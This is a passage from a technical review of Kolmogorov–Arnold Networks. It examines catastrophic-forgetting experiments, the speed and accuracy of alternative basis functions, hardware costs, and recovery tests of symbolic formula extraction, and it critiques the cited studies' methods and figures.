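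A lower error can be misleading if it was calculated incorrectly. In the skyrmion study, some runs of a KAN with Gaussian bumps seemed to reach unusually low energies because the numerical integration had missed part of the energy. The researchers noticed because they knew in advance the correct value of the field's topological charge, which is roughly the number of times the field wraps around.

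## Sequential-training experiments on catastrophic forgetting

In the comparisons so far, researchers trained each network on all its data at once, but the claim that KANs do not forget concerns networks that learn one task after another. When an MLP learns a second task, it usually becomes much worse at the first, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. This happens because training changes parameters that the first task depends on, and there are no old examples to correct the changes. One way to measure forgetting is the increase in error on an old task between the end of training on that task and the end of training on all tasks.

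### The locality argument and the five peaks

Liu and colleagues expected KANs to resist forgetting because B-splines are local. At any input, at most four basis functions of a cubic spline are nonzero, so a training example changes at most four of the spline's coefficients, out of 203 when G = 200. MLPs lack this protection because activation functions such as ReLU are not local.

"KAN: Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks" tests for catastrophic forgetting using a function of one input with five Gaussian peaks. A KAN and an MLP were each trained on the data around one peak at a time. The KAN changed its curve only where the current data lay, so it kept the earlier peaks. The MLP reshaped its whole curve in every phase and lost those peaks.

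Cacciatore, Morelli and colleagues (2024), in *A Preliminary Study on Continual Learning in Computer Vision Using Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, repeated the test with a [1,1] KAN, which is a single edge function. The network preserved the earlier peaks only when they kept the edge's two scale factors, $w_b$ and $w_s$, fixed during training. Otherwise each new peak distorted or shifted the earlier ones. Because $w_s$ multiplies the whole spline, raising it from 1 to 1.1 while the network learns the fifth peak also makes the first four peaks grow by 10%. Changing $w_b$ has a similar effect because SiLU(x) is nonzero everywhere except at x = 0. Raising $w_b$ by 0.1 to fit data near x = 1 lifts the curve by 0.07 there and by 0.18 at x = 2, where there may be no data to correct it.

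With the scale factors fixed, this experiment amounts to fitting one spline by gradient descent. Liu and colleagues left open whether the method would work in realistic settings, especially with many inputs, where they were unsure how to define locality.

### Why locality in one variable does not give locality in several

Suppose a KAN layer computes a(x) + b(y), where both curves start at zero, there is no SiLU term, and no basis function covers both 0.2 and 0.8. The first task requires an output of 0 at the points (0.2, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.8), which the layer already gives. The second task requires an output of 1 at (0.2, 0.8). That point is far from the other two, but it shares its x with the first and its y with the second. Gradient descent raises a(0.2) and b(0.8) by ½ each, so the output at both old points rises from 0 to ½.

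The layer could have fit all three points, since setting a(0.2) = b(0.8) = ½ and a(0.8) = b(0.2) = −½ satisfies both tasks. But because of locality, training on the new example does not change a(0.8) or b(0.2), so it never makes the compensating changes that would preserve the old task.

A spline on a two-dimensional grid would keep the three points separate, but the number of grid cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs. KANs avoid this growth by using the same one-variable curves for many combinations of inputs, which is why learning one combination disturbs others.

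Images make the overlap much worse. In a set of handwritten digits, many pixels range from black to white whichever digits the network is learning. With G = 5 and k = 3, each pixel value typically activates four of the eight basis functions on an edge, so one image can change about half of the spline coefficients in the first layer. Deeper layers have the same problem because very different inputs can produce the same value at a hidden node. In the KAN that multiplies two numbers, for example, the inputs (3, 2) and (2.5, 2.5) both give 5 at the first hidden node. Any change in the first layer also alters the inputs to later layers, even if the later layers' own coefficients stay the same.

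Lee, Gomes and colleagues (2025) confirmed in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks Still Catastrophically Forget but Differently from MLP* that KANs forget on more complex datasets whose tasks have overlapping features. Unmodified KANs often forgot more than MLPs.

### Learning handwritten digits a few at a time

The difficulty of retaining old tasks depends on what the network has to do at test time. In task-incremental learning, each example comes with a label identifying its task. In domain-incremental learning, the inputs change from task to task but the possible answers stay the same. Class-incremental learning is the hardest, because each task adds new classes and the network has to choose among all the classes seen so far without a task label.

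Yu and colleagues ran a class-incremental test on the MNIST digits as part of their comparison at equal size and equal compute. The networks learned the digits 0 to 2, then 3 to 5, then 6 to 9, with one pass through the data for each group. The table gives the final accuracy on each group, in percent, at the largest parameter budget and the largest FLOP budget:

| Network | Budget | Digits 0–2 | Digits 3–5 | Digits 6–9 |
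|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAN | 0.4 million parameters | 0 | 0 | 95.1 |
| MLP | 0.4 million parameters | 74.5 | 64.6 | 87.7 |
| KAN | 3.7 million FLOPs | 0 | 0 | 95.9 |
| MLP | 3.7 million FLOPs | 50.5 | 55.0 | 95.4 |

The KANs also ended at 0% accuracy on the first two groups at all six smaller budgets. Random guessing among ten digits would get about 10% right, so the KANs must have almost stopped choosing the old digits. One likely reason is that the last task contains only the digits 6 to 9, so lowering the outputs for the other six digits reduces the error on every image. A network can do this while its hidden layers still carry information about the old digits, so a score of 0% does not mean that all of that information is lost.

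The training settings limit what the comparison can show. A network that takes larger steps learns the new task faster but tends to forget more of the old one, and the same learning rate can affect splines and ordinary weights differently. Yu and colleagues used one pass per task and learning rates from their other experiments, without looking for settings that reduce forgetting. At 0.4 million parameters, the KAN learned the last group of digits better than the MLP. At 3.7 million FLOPs, however, the two performed almost equally on the last group, and the MLP still recognised about half of the older digits. Faster learning of the new digits is therefore unlikely to fully explain why the KAN forgot more.

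Cacciatore and colleagues divided MNIST into five tasks of two digits each. They trained MLPs and two versions of KANs on these tasks in sequence, one using the original software, PyKAN, and the other using EfficientKAN, a faster rewrite. All the networks had about 914,000 parameters, and each kind was trained with 200 combinations of learning rate, learning-rate decay and number of passes. The best EfficientKAN network reached 52% accuracy on all ten digits, compared with 40% for the best MLP and 28% for the best PyKAN network. A network that classified only the two most recent digits correctly would score about 20%.

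The two KANs had the same shape, grid size and spline order, yet their scores differed by 24 points, twice EfficientKAN's lead over the MLP. Software and training details evidently mattered at least as much as the choice between a KAN and an MLP. Cacciatore and colleagues also picked each network's best run by test accuracy, so some of the differences may be due to luck.

EfficientKAN achieved its score partly by learning slowly. It mastered the first four digits, which brought it to 40%, then gained 5 points from the third task, 7 from the fourth and none from the fifth. By the fifth task, its learning rate had fallen to about 0.000004, and it learned almost nothing about the digits 8 and 9. Neither KAN could learn the digits in sequence unless training could adjust $w_s$, and the same adjustment spoils the five-peak demonstration. In a smaller test with convolutional networks, which apply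 the same small filter across an image, every version forgot heavily, with or without KAN layers.

The KANs that forgot less were still not readable. EfficientKAN does not directly support pruning or symbolic extraction. A [784,128,10] KAN has 101,632 edge functions, and Cacciatore and colleagues remark that a formula for a network of this size would be meaningless.

### Conditions under which forgetting falls

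In *Catastrophic Forgetting in Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, Rahman, Wang and colleagues (2025) relate forgetting to overlap, the total length of the input range on which an edge function is nonzero for both an old and a new task. They derive an upper bound on forgetting that is proportional to the largest overlap on any edge, so the bound is zero when there is no overlap. Standard KAN edges always have some overlap because of their SiLU term, so in their experiments they apply a threshold of 0.01 when measuring it.

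They tested how the grid affects forgetting by teaching a [2,3,2] KAN to add two digits. The first task was to add 1 to each digit from 1 to 9, the second to add 2, and so on up to 5. Each task included both orders, such as 1 + 7 and 7 + 1, so both inputs covered the same range in every task. Even with only two inputs, the KAN forgot earlier sums as it learned new ones. Increasing G from 10 to 20 halved the width of the basis functions but reduced forgetting by only 16% for the first task and 26% to 36% for the next three.

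A KAN that added binary numbers one bit at a time forgot almost nothing. But the rule it learned has only eight possible inputs, each consisting of two bits and a carry, and the first task already contained seven of them. The later tasks therefore added at most one new input and did not contradict the old answers. These conditions would help any network and have little to do with locality.

Rahman and colleagues also conclude that forgetting grows exponentially with the intrinsic dimension of the data (the number of independent ways the examples vary), but their theorem does not support this. The theorem bounds the expected overlap by a constant times $r^{d_1+d_2}$, where r limits the width of the active range and $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the dimensions of the two tasks. With r = 0.1, this factor falls from 10⁻² for two one-dimensional tasks to 10⁻¹⁰ for two five-dimensional tasks, so the bound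 predicts less forgetting in higher dimensions.

The experiments are better evidence that complex data are harder to learn without forgetting. Rahman and colleagues replaced the MLP layers of a small image transformer with KAN layers and compared the two versions. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the KAN version generally forgot less, especially over a short sequence of tasks. With up to eight images per task, it kept 100% accuracy on the first task after learning the second, while the MLP version fell to about 80%. On the more varied Tiny-ImageNet, the MLP version forgot less. The MLP version's training included a penalty on changing weights important for earlier tasks, which the KAN version's did not. Adding layers increased forgetting in both.

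They then tried KANs as adapters, which are small trainable parts added to a frozen language model. They taught two Llama 2 models altered facts, such as that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden, in five batches of two to five facts. They trained both KAN and standard adapters with the penalty on changing important weights. After the last batch, the KAN adapters had retained more of the earlier facts in 9 of 16 comparisons at the smaller adapter size and in 13 of 16 at the larger. However, the smaller KAN adapters had about nine times as many trainable parameters as the standard ones, so the architecture may not explain the advantage.

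Lee and colleagues likewise found that KANs could do better than MLPs when combined with methods designed to prevent forgetting, such as replaying some old examples and protecting important weights.

The largest gains came from a modified KAN layer at the end of a pretrained image model. In *KAC*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2025) first replaced the model's final linear classifier with an ordinary KAN layer, which increased forgetting. When they tested the two parts of the edge functions separately, the B-splines caused a severe drop in accuracy. They suggest that a single spline layer fits high-dimensional data poorly, so the rest of the model has to change more for each new task.

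They then replaced the splines with four Gaussian bumps per input. When one of the models learned a dataset of 200 bird species in 40 steps, this change raised its final accuracy from 37.8% to 64.6%. With five steps, the accuracy rose less, from 78.7% to 85.6%. According to the supplement to *KAC*, the change made little difference on CIFAR-100, where the pretrained models already did well.

Extra parameters do not seem to explain these gains. In Hu and colleagues' 20-step test on another image dataset, the same model reached 74.4% with a linear classifier, 77.9% with the Gaussian layer, and 73.6% with an MLP that had about as many parameters as the Gaussian layer. Strict locality is not a good explanation either. The four Gaussians are so wide that an input at the centre of one still produces 41% of the maximum response in its nearest neighbour, so training on one input value also changes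 the curve well away from it.

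## Speed and accuracy measurements of alternative basis functions

The Gaussian functions that Hu and colleagues used to reduce forgetting began as a way to make KANs faster. Almost any family of one-variable functions can replace B-splines on the edges, and dozens have been tried. Most researchers wanted to cut training time, but a new basis also changes how the network trains and what a person can read from its curves.

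### Why B-spline layers are slow

KAN software usually builds cubic bumps from lower-degree ones with the Cox–de Boor recursion. If the grid points are one unit apart and $B_k$ is the bump of degree k that starts at 0, then

$$B_k(x)=\frac{x\,B_{k-1}(x)+(k+1-x)\,B_{k-1}(x-1)}{k}.$$

The recursion starts from $B_0$, which is 1 between 0 and 1 and 0 elsewhere. Each round needs the results of the previous one, but graphics processors are fastest when doing one large batch of identical operations. At most k + 1 of the G + k basis functions are nonzero at any input, but Khalid, Freire and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hardware-Oriented Inference Complexity of Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* that it is often faster on such a processor to calculate all of them than to look up which are nonzero.

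PyKAN, the original software, was needlessly slow because it copied every input once for each output node and evaluated the same bumps again for each copy. A layer with 100 outputs therefore evaluated them 100 times. EfficientKAN evaluates the bumps once per input, a change that PyKAN adopted in June 2024. *KANLib* (Hoever and Schiele, 2026) reports that EfficientKAN also weights and adds the bumps in a single matrix multiplication. This is fast, but it returns only the total at each node, not the output of each edge. PyKAN needs the separate outputs for a training penalty that favours using few edges, which helps to make small KANs readable. EfficientKAN gives up this penalty for some of its speed and penalises the spline coefficients instead.

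Qiu and colleagues counted the operations in three networks of almost equal size. A [2,1,1] KAN with 24 parameters needs 564 operations, a [2,6,1] ReLU MLP with 25 parameters needs 36, and a [2,4,1] PowerMLP with 25 parameters needs 40. The formulas in the paper's main text give higher totals for the KAN and the PowerMLP, 612 and 48 excluding SiLU, but the gap is much the same.

The gap in measured time was wider. Across eight tasks on an RTX 4090 graphics card, KANs took between 30 and 109 times as long to train as MLPs with about as many parameters. Arithmetic alone can't explain this, because a KAN with about 130,000 parameters trained in 90 seconds, only five times as long as one with about 25 parameters, although the tasks differed. In networks this small, the fixed cost of starting many separate operations probably takes up most of the time. Qiu and colleagues also timed PyKAN rather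 than one of the faster rewrites.

### The main replacements

Apart from the rational function, which is a single quotient, each basis in this table supplies several terms that an edge multiplies by learned coefficients and adds:

| Basis | Form | Where it is nonzero | Treatment of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | $e^{-(x-c)^2/2h^2}$ | Everywhere, but tiny far from c | Must stay near the centres |
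| Wavelet (Mexican hat) | $(1-z^2)\,e^{-z^2/2}$, with $z=(x-t)/s$ | Almost everywhere, but tiny far from t | Must stay near t |
| Chebyshev | $T_i(\tanh x)$ | Almost everywhere | Squashed to between −1 and 1 |
| Fourier | $\cos(i\omega x)$ and $\sin(i\omega x)$ | Almost everywhere | Any, but the curve repeats |
| Rational | $P(x)/Q(x)$ | Almost everywhere | Any |
| Power of ReLU | $\max(0,x-t)^k$ | To the right of t | Any, but large values grow quickly |

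Li (2024), in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks are Radial Basis Function Networks*, found that evenly spaced Gaussians closely reproduce cubic B-splines and can be computed without recursion, and named the resulting software FastKAN. Hoever and Schiele show that the Gaussians no longer match the B-splines when the grid points are unevenly spaced, which rules out grids with more points where there are more data.

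FastKAN keeps its grids fixed and uses layer normalisation, which rescales the values entering a layer so that, for each example, they have mean 0 and variance 1. This keeps the values near the centres but makes the curves harder to read. If x₁ rises, the normalised values of all the other inputs shift too, so the plot for x₁ no longer shows the full effect of changing x₁.

The width h also needs care. If it is a quarter of the distance between centres, the sum of a row of equal bumps falls to 27% of its full height midway between them, so the network can't produce a smooth line. If h is very large, neighbouring bumps are nearly identical and their coefficients are hard to separate in training. *Making Gaussian Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks Reliable and Accurate* (2026) stresses that results depend strongly on h and notes that a recent comparison of bases on physics problems fixed it in advance.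 That comparison may have underrated Gaussians. *Adaptive RBF-KAN* (2026) also tries radial functions that differ from the Gaussian in smoothness.

A wavelet has positive and negative parts that cancel, so it picks up local changes in a curve rather than its overall level. Training can adjust both the position t and the width s, so an edge can place its wavelet over one stretch of its input. But if a wavelet ends up five widths away from all the data, it contributes less than 0.0001 at every example and has almost no gradient to move it back.

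**Chebyshev and other orthogonal polynomials.** The Chebyshev polynomials start with $T_0(u)=1$ and $T_1(u)=u$, and each later one follows from $T_i(u)=2u\,T_{i-1}(u)-T_{i-2}(u)$. They take little computation, and KANs typically use only low degrees. But changing one coefficient changes the whole curve, and the polynomials grow rapidly outside the interval from −1 to 1, so most versions first apply tanh to the input. Since tanh turns 2 into 0.964 and 4 into 0.999, large inputs become almost indistinguishable and their gradients are small. Applying tanh also makes formulas harder to recognise, because even a straight line in x is not a polynomial in tanh x. Training can also be delicate, as it was for the Chebyshev KAN in Jaraiz and colleagues' aerodynamic study.

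In *SW-KAN*, Azarpour and Kazemi (2026) try to avoid saturation by using Stieltjes–Wigert polynomials. These are defined for positive numbers, so the inputs are first squashed into a positive range with $e^{\tanh x}$. This mapping still contains tanh, and its slope at x = 4 is about 0.4% of its slope at zero, so the gradients fade much as before.

Fourier terms (sines and cosines) suit periodic functions and don't require inputs to be squashed into a fixed range. However, an edge made only of these terms returns the same value for inputs 2π/ω apart, where ω is the fundamental frequency, and can only approximate a steady trend with waves. At equal amplitude, higher-frequency terms have steeper slopes, so small changes in the input can cause large changes in the output.

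Qiu and colleagues' PowerMLP avoids the recursion by writing splines as powers of ReLU, but repeated powers can produce very large values. Cubing an input of 10 gives 1,000, and cubing the result gives a billion. PowerMLP includes SiLU terms partly for stability, and when Qiu and colleagues removed them, deep networks failed to learn the function x·exp(−y). In Hoever and Schiele's two-layer spline KANs, removing SiLU slightly reduced the average RMSE, from 0.540 to 0.535, so the term seems to matter more in deeper networks. PowerMLP also applies its powers at the nodes, after mixing the inputs, so it has no separate edge curves to inspect.

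**Rational functions.** The Kolmogorov–Arnold Transformer, which Yang and Wang introduced in 2024, uses

$$F(x)=\frac{a_0+a_1x+\dots+a_5x^5}{1+\lvert b_1x+\dots+b_4x^4\rvert}.$$

The denominator is always at least 1, which prevents division by zero. Groups of inputs share a function to save parameters, and each connection multiplies the function's output by an ordinary weight.

This sharing removes most of what made the original KAN readable. With 768 inputs, 768 outputs and eight groups, each group of 96 inputs shares one function. A standard KAN layer of this size would have 589,824 separate functions, while the grouped layer has eight functions and 589,824 weights. A person could easily look at all eight functions, but would learn little about how the layer treats inputs within a group differently, because that information is in the weights, as it is in an MLP.

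The grouped layers also use a specific initialization, described in *FlashKAT* (Raffel and Chen, 2025), in which one layer's functions start as straight lines and the next layer's as Swish, another name for SiLU. This initialization is meant to keep the signal's variance constant from layer to layer. A node that adds n terms of the form w·F(x) has variance n·Var(w)·E[F(x)²], so the weights need a variance of Var(x)/(n·E[F(x)²]). Raffel and Chen print this ratio upside down, which would not keep the variance constant.

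### Timings on ordinary processors

Li switched off layer normalisation and timed one layer with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and eight basis functions per edge on a V100 graphics card. FastKAN calculated the outputs in 223 microseconds and EfficientKAN in 742, so FastKAN was 3.3 times as fast. Training also requires a backward pass to calculate the gradients. With that included, the times were 925 and 1,160 microseconds, so FastKAN was only 1.25 times as fast.

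Hoever and Schiele compared several implementations on equal terms, including KANLib, which they wrote themselves. They trained [8,30,1] networks to predict Californian house values from 20,640 census records, repeated each run 20 times, and measured speed on a Ryzen 9 9950X, a desktop processor:

| Software | Basis | RMSE | Time for 1,000 inputs (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyKAN | B-spline | 0.541 | 206 |
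| EfficientKAN | B-spline | 0.545 | 142 |
| KANLib | B-spline | 0.540 | 141 |
| KANLib | Gaussian | 0.548 | 45 |
| FastKAN | Gaussian | 0.550 | 41 |

Gaussians made the networks about three times as fast, but the error was roughly 1% to 2% higher. This difference is about as large as the usual variation between runs. With 20 runs each, it is unlikely to come from random starting values alone, but it could easily change with another dataset or another split of the same data. Hoever and Schiele switched off grid movement and layer normalisation to isolate the basis functions, so the test does not show how each package performs with the features its users normally rely on. The test also did not include an MLP.

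### Memory traffic

A basis that needs few operations can still be slow. The grouped rational layer requires only slightly more arithmetic than an MLP layer, but Raffel and Chen found that transformers containing it took more than 100 times as long to train as standard ones.

Raffel and Chen traced the problem by timing the rational function alone on an RTX 4060 Ti graphics card, with an input of about 155 million numbers. Calculating the outputs took 5 milliseconds, but the backward pass took 1.03 seconds. Neither time changed noticeably when they repeated the arithmetic eight times, so arithmetic was not the bottleneck.

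Adding up the gradients caused the delay. Each of the 155 million numbers affects the gradients of ten coefficients, and the eight groups have only 80 coefficients in total. The original code therefore made about 1.5 billion additions to 80 running totals in the card's slow main memory. Two threads can't safely update the same total at once, so most threads spent their time waiting.

Raffel and Chen's replacement, FlashKAT, divides the input into blocks, adds up the gradients within each block in fast memory, and updates the running totals once per block. This cut the backward pass to 7.3 milliseconds, making it about 140 times as fast, without changing the formula or the basis. The average rounding error in the gradients also fell about a hundredfold, because the new code adds the numbers in a better order. The measured speed of a KAN variant can therefore depend much more on the quality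 of its code than on its mathematics.

### Costs on dedicated chips

Some devices, such as equipment for optical communication, run a trained network on a chip built for that purpose. Such a chip can look up basis values in a stored table and skip the spline bumps that are zero. Khalid and colleagues counted the multiplications that remain for each connection:

| Network | Formula | Setting | Multiplications |
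|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 1 | – | 1 |
| B-spline KAN | k + 3 | k = 3 | 6 |
| Gaussian KAN | number of centres + 1 | 5 centres | 6 |
| Chebyshev KAN | degree + 2 | degree 5 | 7 |
| Fourier KAN | 2G + 1 | G = 5 | 11 |

An edge with a cubic spline needs six multiplications, whatever the grid size. One locates the input on the grid, one weights the SiLU term, and four weight the active basis functions. With G = 50, an edge with 53 Gaussians instead of a spline would need 54. B-splines were the slowest option in the desktop test, but they need among the least computation on a chip that can skip the inactive basis functions.

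Even so, a KAN has to be much narrower than an MLP to use the same number of multiplications. A [3,64,64,2] MLP uses as many as a spline KAN with hidden layers of about 25 nodes or a Fourier KAN with hidden layers of about 18. Khalid and colleagues did not test whether the narrower KANs would be as accurate as the MLP.

The counts were also not checked against a physical chip. They assume full-precision tables and leave out the time and energy needed to move data. KANs store several coefficients per edge, so they fill on-chip memory at smaller widths than MLPs do and would then have to fetch data from slower off-chip memory.

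### Whether any basis is consistently best

No basis is consistently the most accurate. Splines were slightly ahead of Gaussians on the housing data, but Gaussians did far better in Hu and colleagues' image classifiers. In Qiu and colleagues' tests on 15 special functions, PowerMLPs had the lowest error on 11 at about 25 parameters and on 10 at about 700, but they did worse than ordinary MLPs on both image datasets. In Farea and Celebi's tests, the best basis depended on the differential equation. Azarpour and Kazemi report that Seydi compared 18 polynomial families and found none that was consistently best, although they describe the comparison as a test on handwritten digits alone.

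Published results probably make new variants look better than they are. The May 2026 edition of *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* lists 26 reported outcomes for differential equations. The KAN is never reported as worse than the MLP, and only four outcomes are ties. Many of these results come from researchers testing their own variant against a plain MLP, and researchers have little reason to publish a new basis that performs worse. The guide presents these outcomes as tendencies, not definitive results.

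The guide's entries can also leave out important conditions. Its entry for the study by Yu and colleagues records that KANs beat MLPs on symbolic functions. This is true at equal parameter counts, but most of the advantage disappeared at equal FLOPs.

Baselines are another weakness. Qiu and colleagues' larger KAN had the fixed shape [2,2,1,1] with G = 100, whereas Liu and colleagues had tried several depths and refined the grids in stages. PowerMLP therefore beat one particular KAN, which may not have been the best available at that size. Azarpour and Kazemi report 98.24% accuracy on handwritten digits, higher than any of the 18 families in Seydi's study. But many kinds of network do well on this dataset, and Li, who also used it, remarked that it is not the best test of KANs.

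A convincing comparison would require tuning the Gaussian width, polynomial degree and learning rate separately for each basis, and using equally well-optimised code for all of them. Without these steps, a small benchmark can show that a variant works and is fast on a particular machine, but not that its basis is better in general.

The choice of basis also affects what someone can conclude from a curve. A spline can take many shapes, so one that ends up looking like a sine wave is some evidence of a sine in the data, whereas an edge built from a few Fourier terms will look wavy almost regardless of the data. Choosing a basis to suit the expected formula may make the network more accurate, but it also makes the resulting curves weaker evidence for that formula.

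## Recovery tests of formula extraction, compared with symbolic regression

A spline that looks like a sine wave suggests, but does not prove, that the formula behind the data contains a sine. A recovery test generates data from a known formula and checks whether extraction returns that formula. Running symbolic regression on the same data gives a baseline for comparison.

### The extraction procedure

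Liu and colleagues extract a formula in five steps:

1. Train a KAN that is larger than necessary, with penalties that favour using few edges.
2. Prune the hidden nodes that contribute little.
3. Fit each remaining curve with candidates from a library of named functions.
4. Choose one candidate per edge and put it in place of the spline.
5. Retrain the constants inside the chosen functions and write out the result.

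The penalties depend on the average size of an edge function's output over the P training examples, called its L1 norm:

$$|\phi|_1=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{s=1}^{P}|\phi(x_s)|.$$

The norm of a layer, $|\Phi|_1$, is the sum of the norms of its edges. If $p_{ij}=|\phi_{ij}|_1/|\Phi|_1$ is the share of one edge, the entropy of the layer is

$$S(\Phi)=-\sum_{i,j}p_{ij}\log p_{ij}.$$

Training minimises the prediction error plus λ times the sum of all the layers' norms and entropies. In their tests on special functions and physics equations, Liu and colleagues set λ to 0.01 or 0.001. They found that the L1 term alone was not enough. Two edges with norms of 0.5 add as much to the L1 term as one edge with a norm of 1, but their entropy is log 2 ≈ 0.69, while the single edge's is 0. The entropy term therefore favours networks in which a few edges hold most of the total norm.

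A hidden node's incoming score is the largest norm among the edges that enter it, and its outgoing score is the largest among those that leave it. By default, pruning removes every node with either score at or below 0.01. These scores are imperfect measures of importance. An edge that always outputs 1 has a norm of 1, although it passes on no information. A network can also lower the penalty by shrinking all the curves that enter a node and compensating in the next curve, which might push a useful node below the threshold.

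For each remaining edge, the software looks for constants that make

$$\phi(x)\approx c\,f(ax+b)+d,$$

where f is a library function such as sine or logarithm. It searches over a grid of values for a and b and repeats the search around the best ones. For each pair, ordinary linear regression gives the best c and d. The user can choose f from the plot or ask the software to rank the candidates.

### A worked extraction

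Liu and colleagues demonstrate the procedure on data from exp(sin(πx) + y²). They start with a [2,5,1] KAN, which has 15 edges. After they train it with the penalties, four of the five hidden nodes appear useless, and pruning them leaves a [2,1,1] KAN with three edges. The plots show a wave for x, a parabola for y and an exponential curve at the output. The user sets these edges to sine, square and exponential, which leaves 12 constants to retrain. The result is 1.0·exp(1.0y² + 1.0 sin(3.14x)), the correct formula with π rounded to two decimals.

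The 12 constants have no unique correct values. For example, the sine edge could add 0.5 to its output and the exponential edge could multiply its own output by e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.61. The two changes cancel when the software writes out the formula, so they are harmless.

Pruning and separate fitting make the search manageable. With a library of 25 functions, pruning the network from 15 edges to three reduces the possible combinations from about 9 × 10²⁰ to 25³ = 15,625. Fitting each of the three edges separately then takes only 75 fits.

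Liu and colleagues treat a loss at the level of machine precision as the sign that the formula is right. This is a strong check when the data contain no noise. But if the measurements have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, even the true formula has a mean squared error of about 0.01, and a wrong formula that stays close to it will score almost the same.

In another of their examples, a [4,3,3,1] KAN trained on the distance formula √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²) shrank to the expected [4,2,1,1]. A KAN trained on tanh(5(x₁⁴ + x₂⁴ + x₃⁴ − 1)) learned both the fourth powers and the tanh. A KAN trained to find the first decimal digit of a number learned curves that were spikes at the matching positions, which are easy to understand but have no standard name. These examples show that training can find the right structure, but they don't measure how often it does.

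### Curves that match several functions, or none

On inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, the curve 1.414 tanh(0.707x) differs from sin x by less than 0.001. A program that fits c·f(ax+b)+d to data from this short interval has almost no basis for choosing between tanh and sine. The choice matters if someone uses the formula outside that interval, because at x = 3 the sine is 0.14 and the tanh curve is 1.37.

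Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, identify such near-ties as one of two main weaknesses of standard extraction. The search for a and b can also stop at a poor local solution, so a small change in the trained curve can change which function is selected. A preference for simple functions can break ties, but Sovrano and colleagues switched it off in their tests. They argue that hand-assigned complexity scores can favour a wrong function for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

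Other curves resemble no named function. *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (Bagrow and Bongard, 2026) gives an example in which a KAN with an added multiplication node was trained on sin(x)/x. The network could have multiplied sin x by 1/x. It predicted accurately, but no short formula could reproduce any of its active curves to the required precision.

Bagrow and Bongard define a network's symbolic fidelity as the share of its active edges that a short formula can reproduce. They count an edge as active if its output accounts for enough of the variation at the next node, which excludes constant edges even when their norms are large. They then fit the curve on each active edge with one, two or three library functions, each with its own constants.

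Standard extraction gives each edge one function, but on four real datasets, a single function explained at least 99% of the variance in only 3% to 26% of a standard KAN's active curves. Allowing three functions per edge raised the range to 34% to 83%, but the resulting formula would be much longer. These KANs were not pruned, and pruning might have left simpler curves. Real data also may not follow any short formula.

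### How errors spread through the network

The other weakness Sovrano and colleagues identify is that standard extraction fits each edge in isolation. A replacement function can match its own edge's curve well and still disrupt the edges after it. Suppose a slightly wrong function shifts a hidden node from 2 to 2.02 and the next edge applies an exponential. The output is then off by about e² × 0.02 ≈ 0.15. If the next edge is a logarithm and the shift takes its input below zero, the output is undefined. Retraining the constants can repair some of this damage, but it can't change which function was chosen, for example from a tanh to a sine.

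Sovrano and colleagues measured how fragile extraction is, using ten of Feynman's physics equations and a library of 25 functions. They varied one setting at a time, such as the network's width, the strength of the penalties, the number of pruning rounds or the random seed.

For the kinetic-energy formula ½m(u² + v² + w²), the mean squared error of standard extraction averaged 1,310 over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 2,210. Because squared errors can't be negative, a spread this large across three runs means that one had an error near 3,900 and the other two averaged about 34. Each seed changed both the starting values and the train-test split, so either could have caused the failure.

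The random seed can also determine which of several true relations a KAN finds. Liu and colleagues made a dataset of six variables with two relations, one among the first three variables and another between the fourth and fifth. They trained KANs to distinguish real rows from rows made by shuffling each column, which requires the network to detect dependence between columns. The network found the first relation with one seed and the second with another, so either run alone would have missed one of them.

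Correlated inputs create a similar ambiguity. If two inputs are nearly equal in the data, a KAN can represent the square of the first by squaring either one, or by adding half the square of each. The entropy penalty favours using one input, but it does not indicate which one belongs in the formula. Noise also makes it harder to choose between functions that fit almost equally well, because it hides the small differences between them. Sovrano and colleagues did not test either effect, and they list heavy noise and sparse observations among the conditions their results do not cover.

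### Choices that the user has to make

Extraction can't return a function that is missing from the library, as with the Bessel curve in Liu and colleagues' example. But a larger library makes the correct function harder to identify, because it contains more functions that fit the same curve.

The user also has to choose the depth. Pruning removes nodes but not layers, so a network that starts with two layers can't become the three-layer network that the distance formula needs. For their tests on the 27 Feynman equations, Liu and colleagues trained 30 KANs per equation, one for every combination of five depths, two penalty strengths and three seeds.

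They then reported two pruned networks for each equation, the smallest one with an RMSE below 0.01 and the one with the lowest error. The two differ in shape for 15 of the 27 equations. For n₀·exp(−a), a [2,1,1] KAN built by hand computes exp(log n₀ − a). The most accurate pruned network has the shape [2,2,1,1,1,2,1], and its formula would have functions nested six deep. Its RMSE was 0.0005, against 0.0035 for the hand-built one, so anyone selecting by accuracy would have chosen the less readable network. The results table gives shapes and errors for these equations but no extracted formulas, so it gives no recovery rate.

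### Two formulas for one function

Even a perfect extraction may return a formula that its user does not recognise. The relativistic rule for adding velocities satisfies

$$\frac{u+v}{1+uv}=\tanh(\operatorname{artanh}u+\operatorname{artanh}v).$$

For u = v = 0.5, the left side is 1/1.25 = 0.8, and the right side is tanh(2 artanh 0.5) ≈ tanh 1.099 ≈ 0.8. Liu and colleagues print arctan where artanh is needed, which would make the right side about 0.73.

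Liu and colleagues' hand-built KAN computes (u + v)/(1 + uv) in five layers. Two multiply u by v, one inverts 1 + uv, and two multiply the result by u + v. Pruning produced a network with only two layers, and Liu and colleagues suggest that a physicist who didn't know the concept of rapidity could discover it from this smaller network.

The evidence for this is weaker than it first seems. The rapidity formula, tanh(artanh u + artanh v), needs one hidden node, but the pruned network had two, with shape [2,2,1]. Its depth is consistent with the formula. The extra node may be there because artanh u grows without limit as u approaches 1, and a spline cannot follow it there. Nobody could read the exact formula off the network without first removing or explaining the second node.

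Such equivalent forms make recovery tests harder to score. A symbol-by-symbol comparison would count the tanh version as a failure, although it is correct. Sovrano and colleagues note that "correct recovery" has no unique meaning without a rule for deciding when two expressions are equivalent, and treat recovered formulas as qualitative evidence rather than counting exact matches.

### Choosing functions by their effect on the whole network

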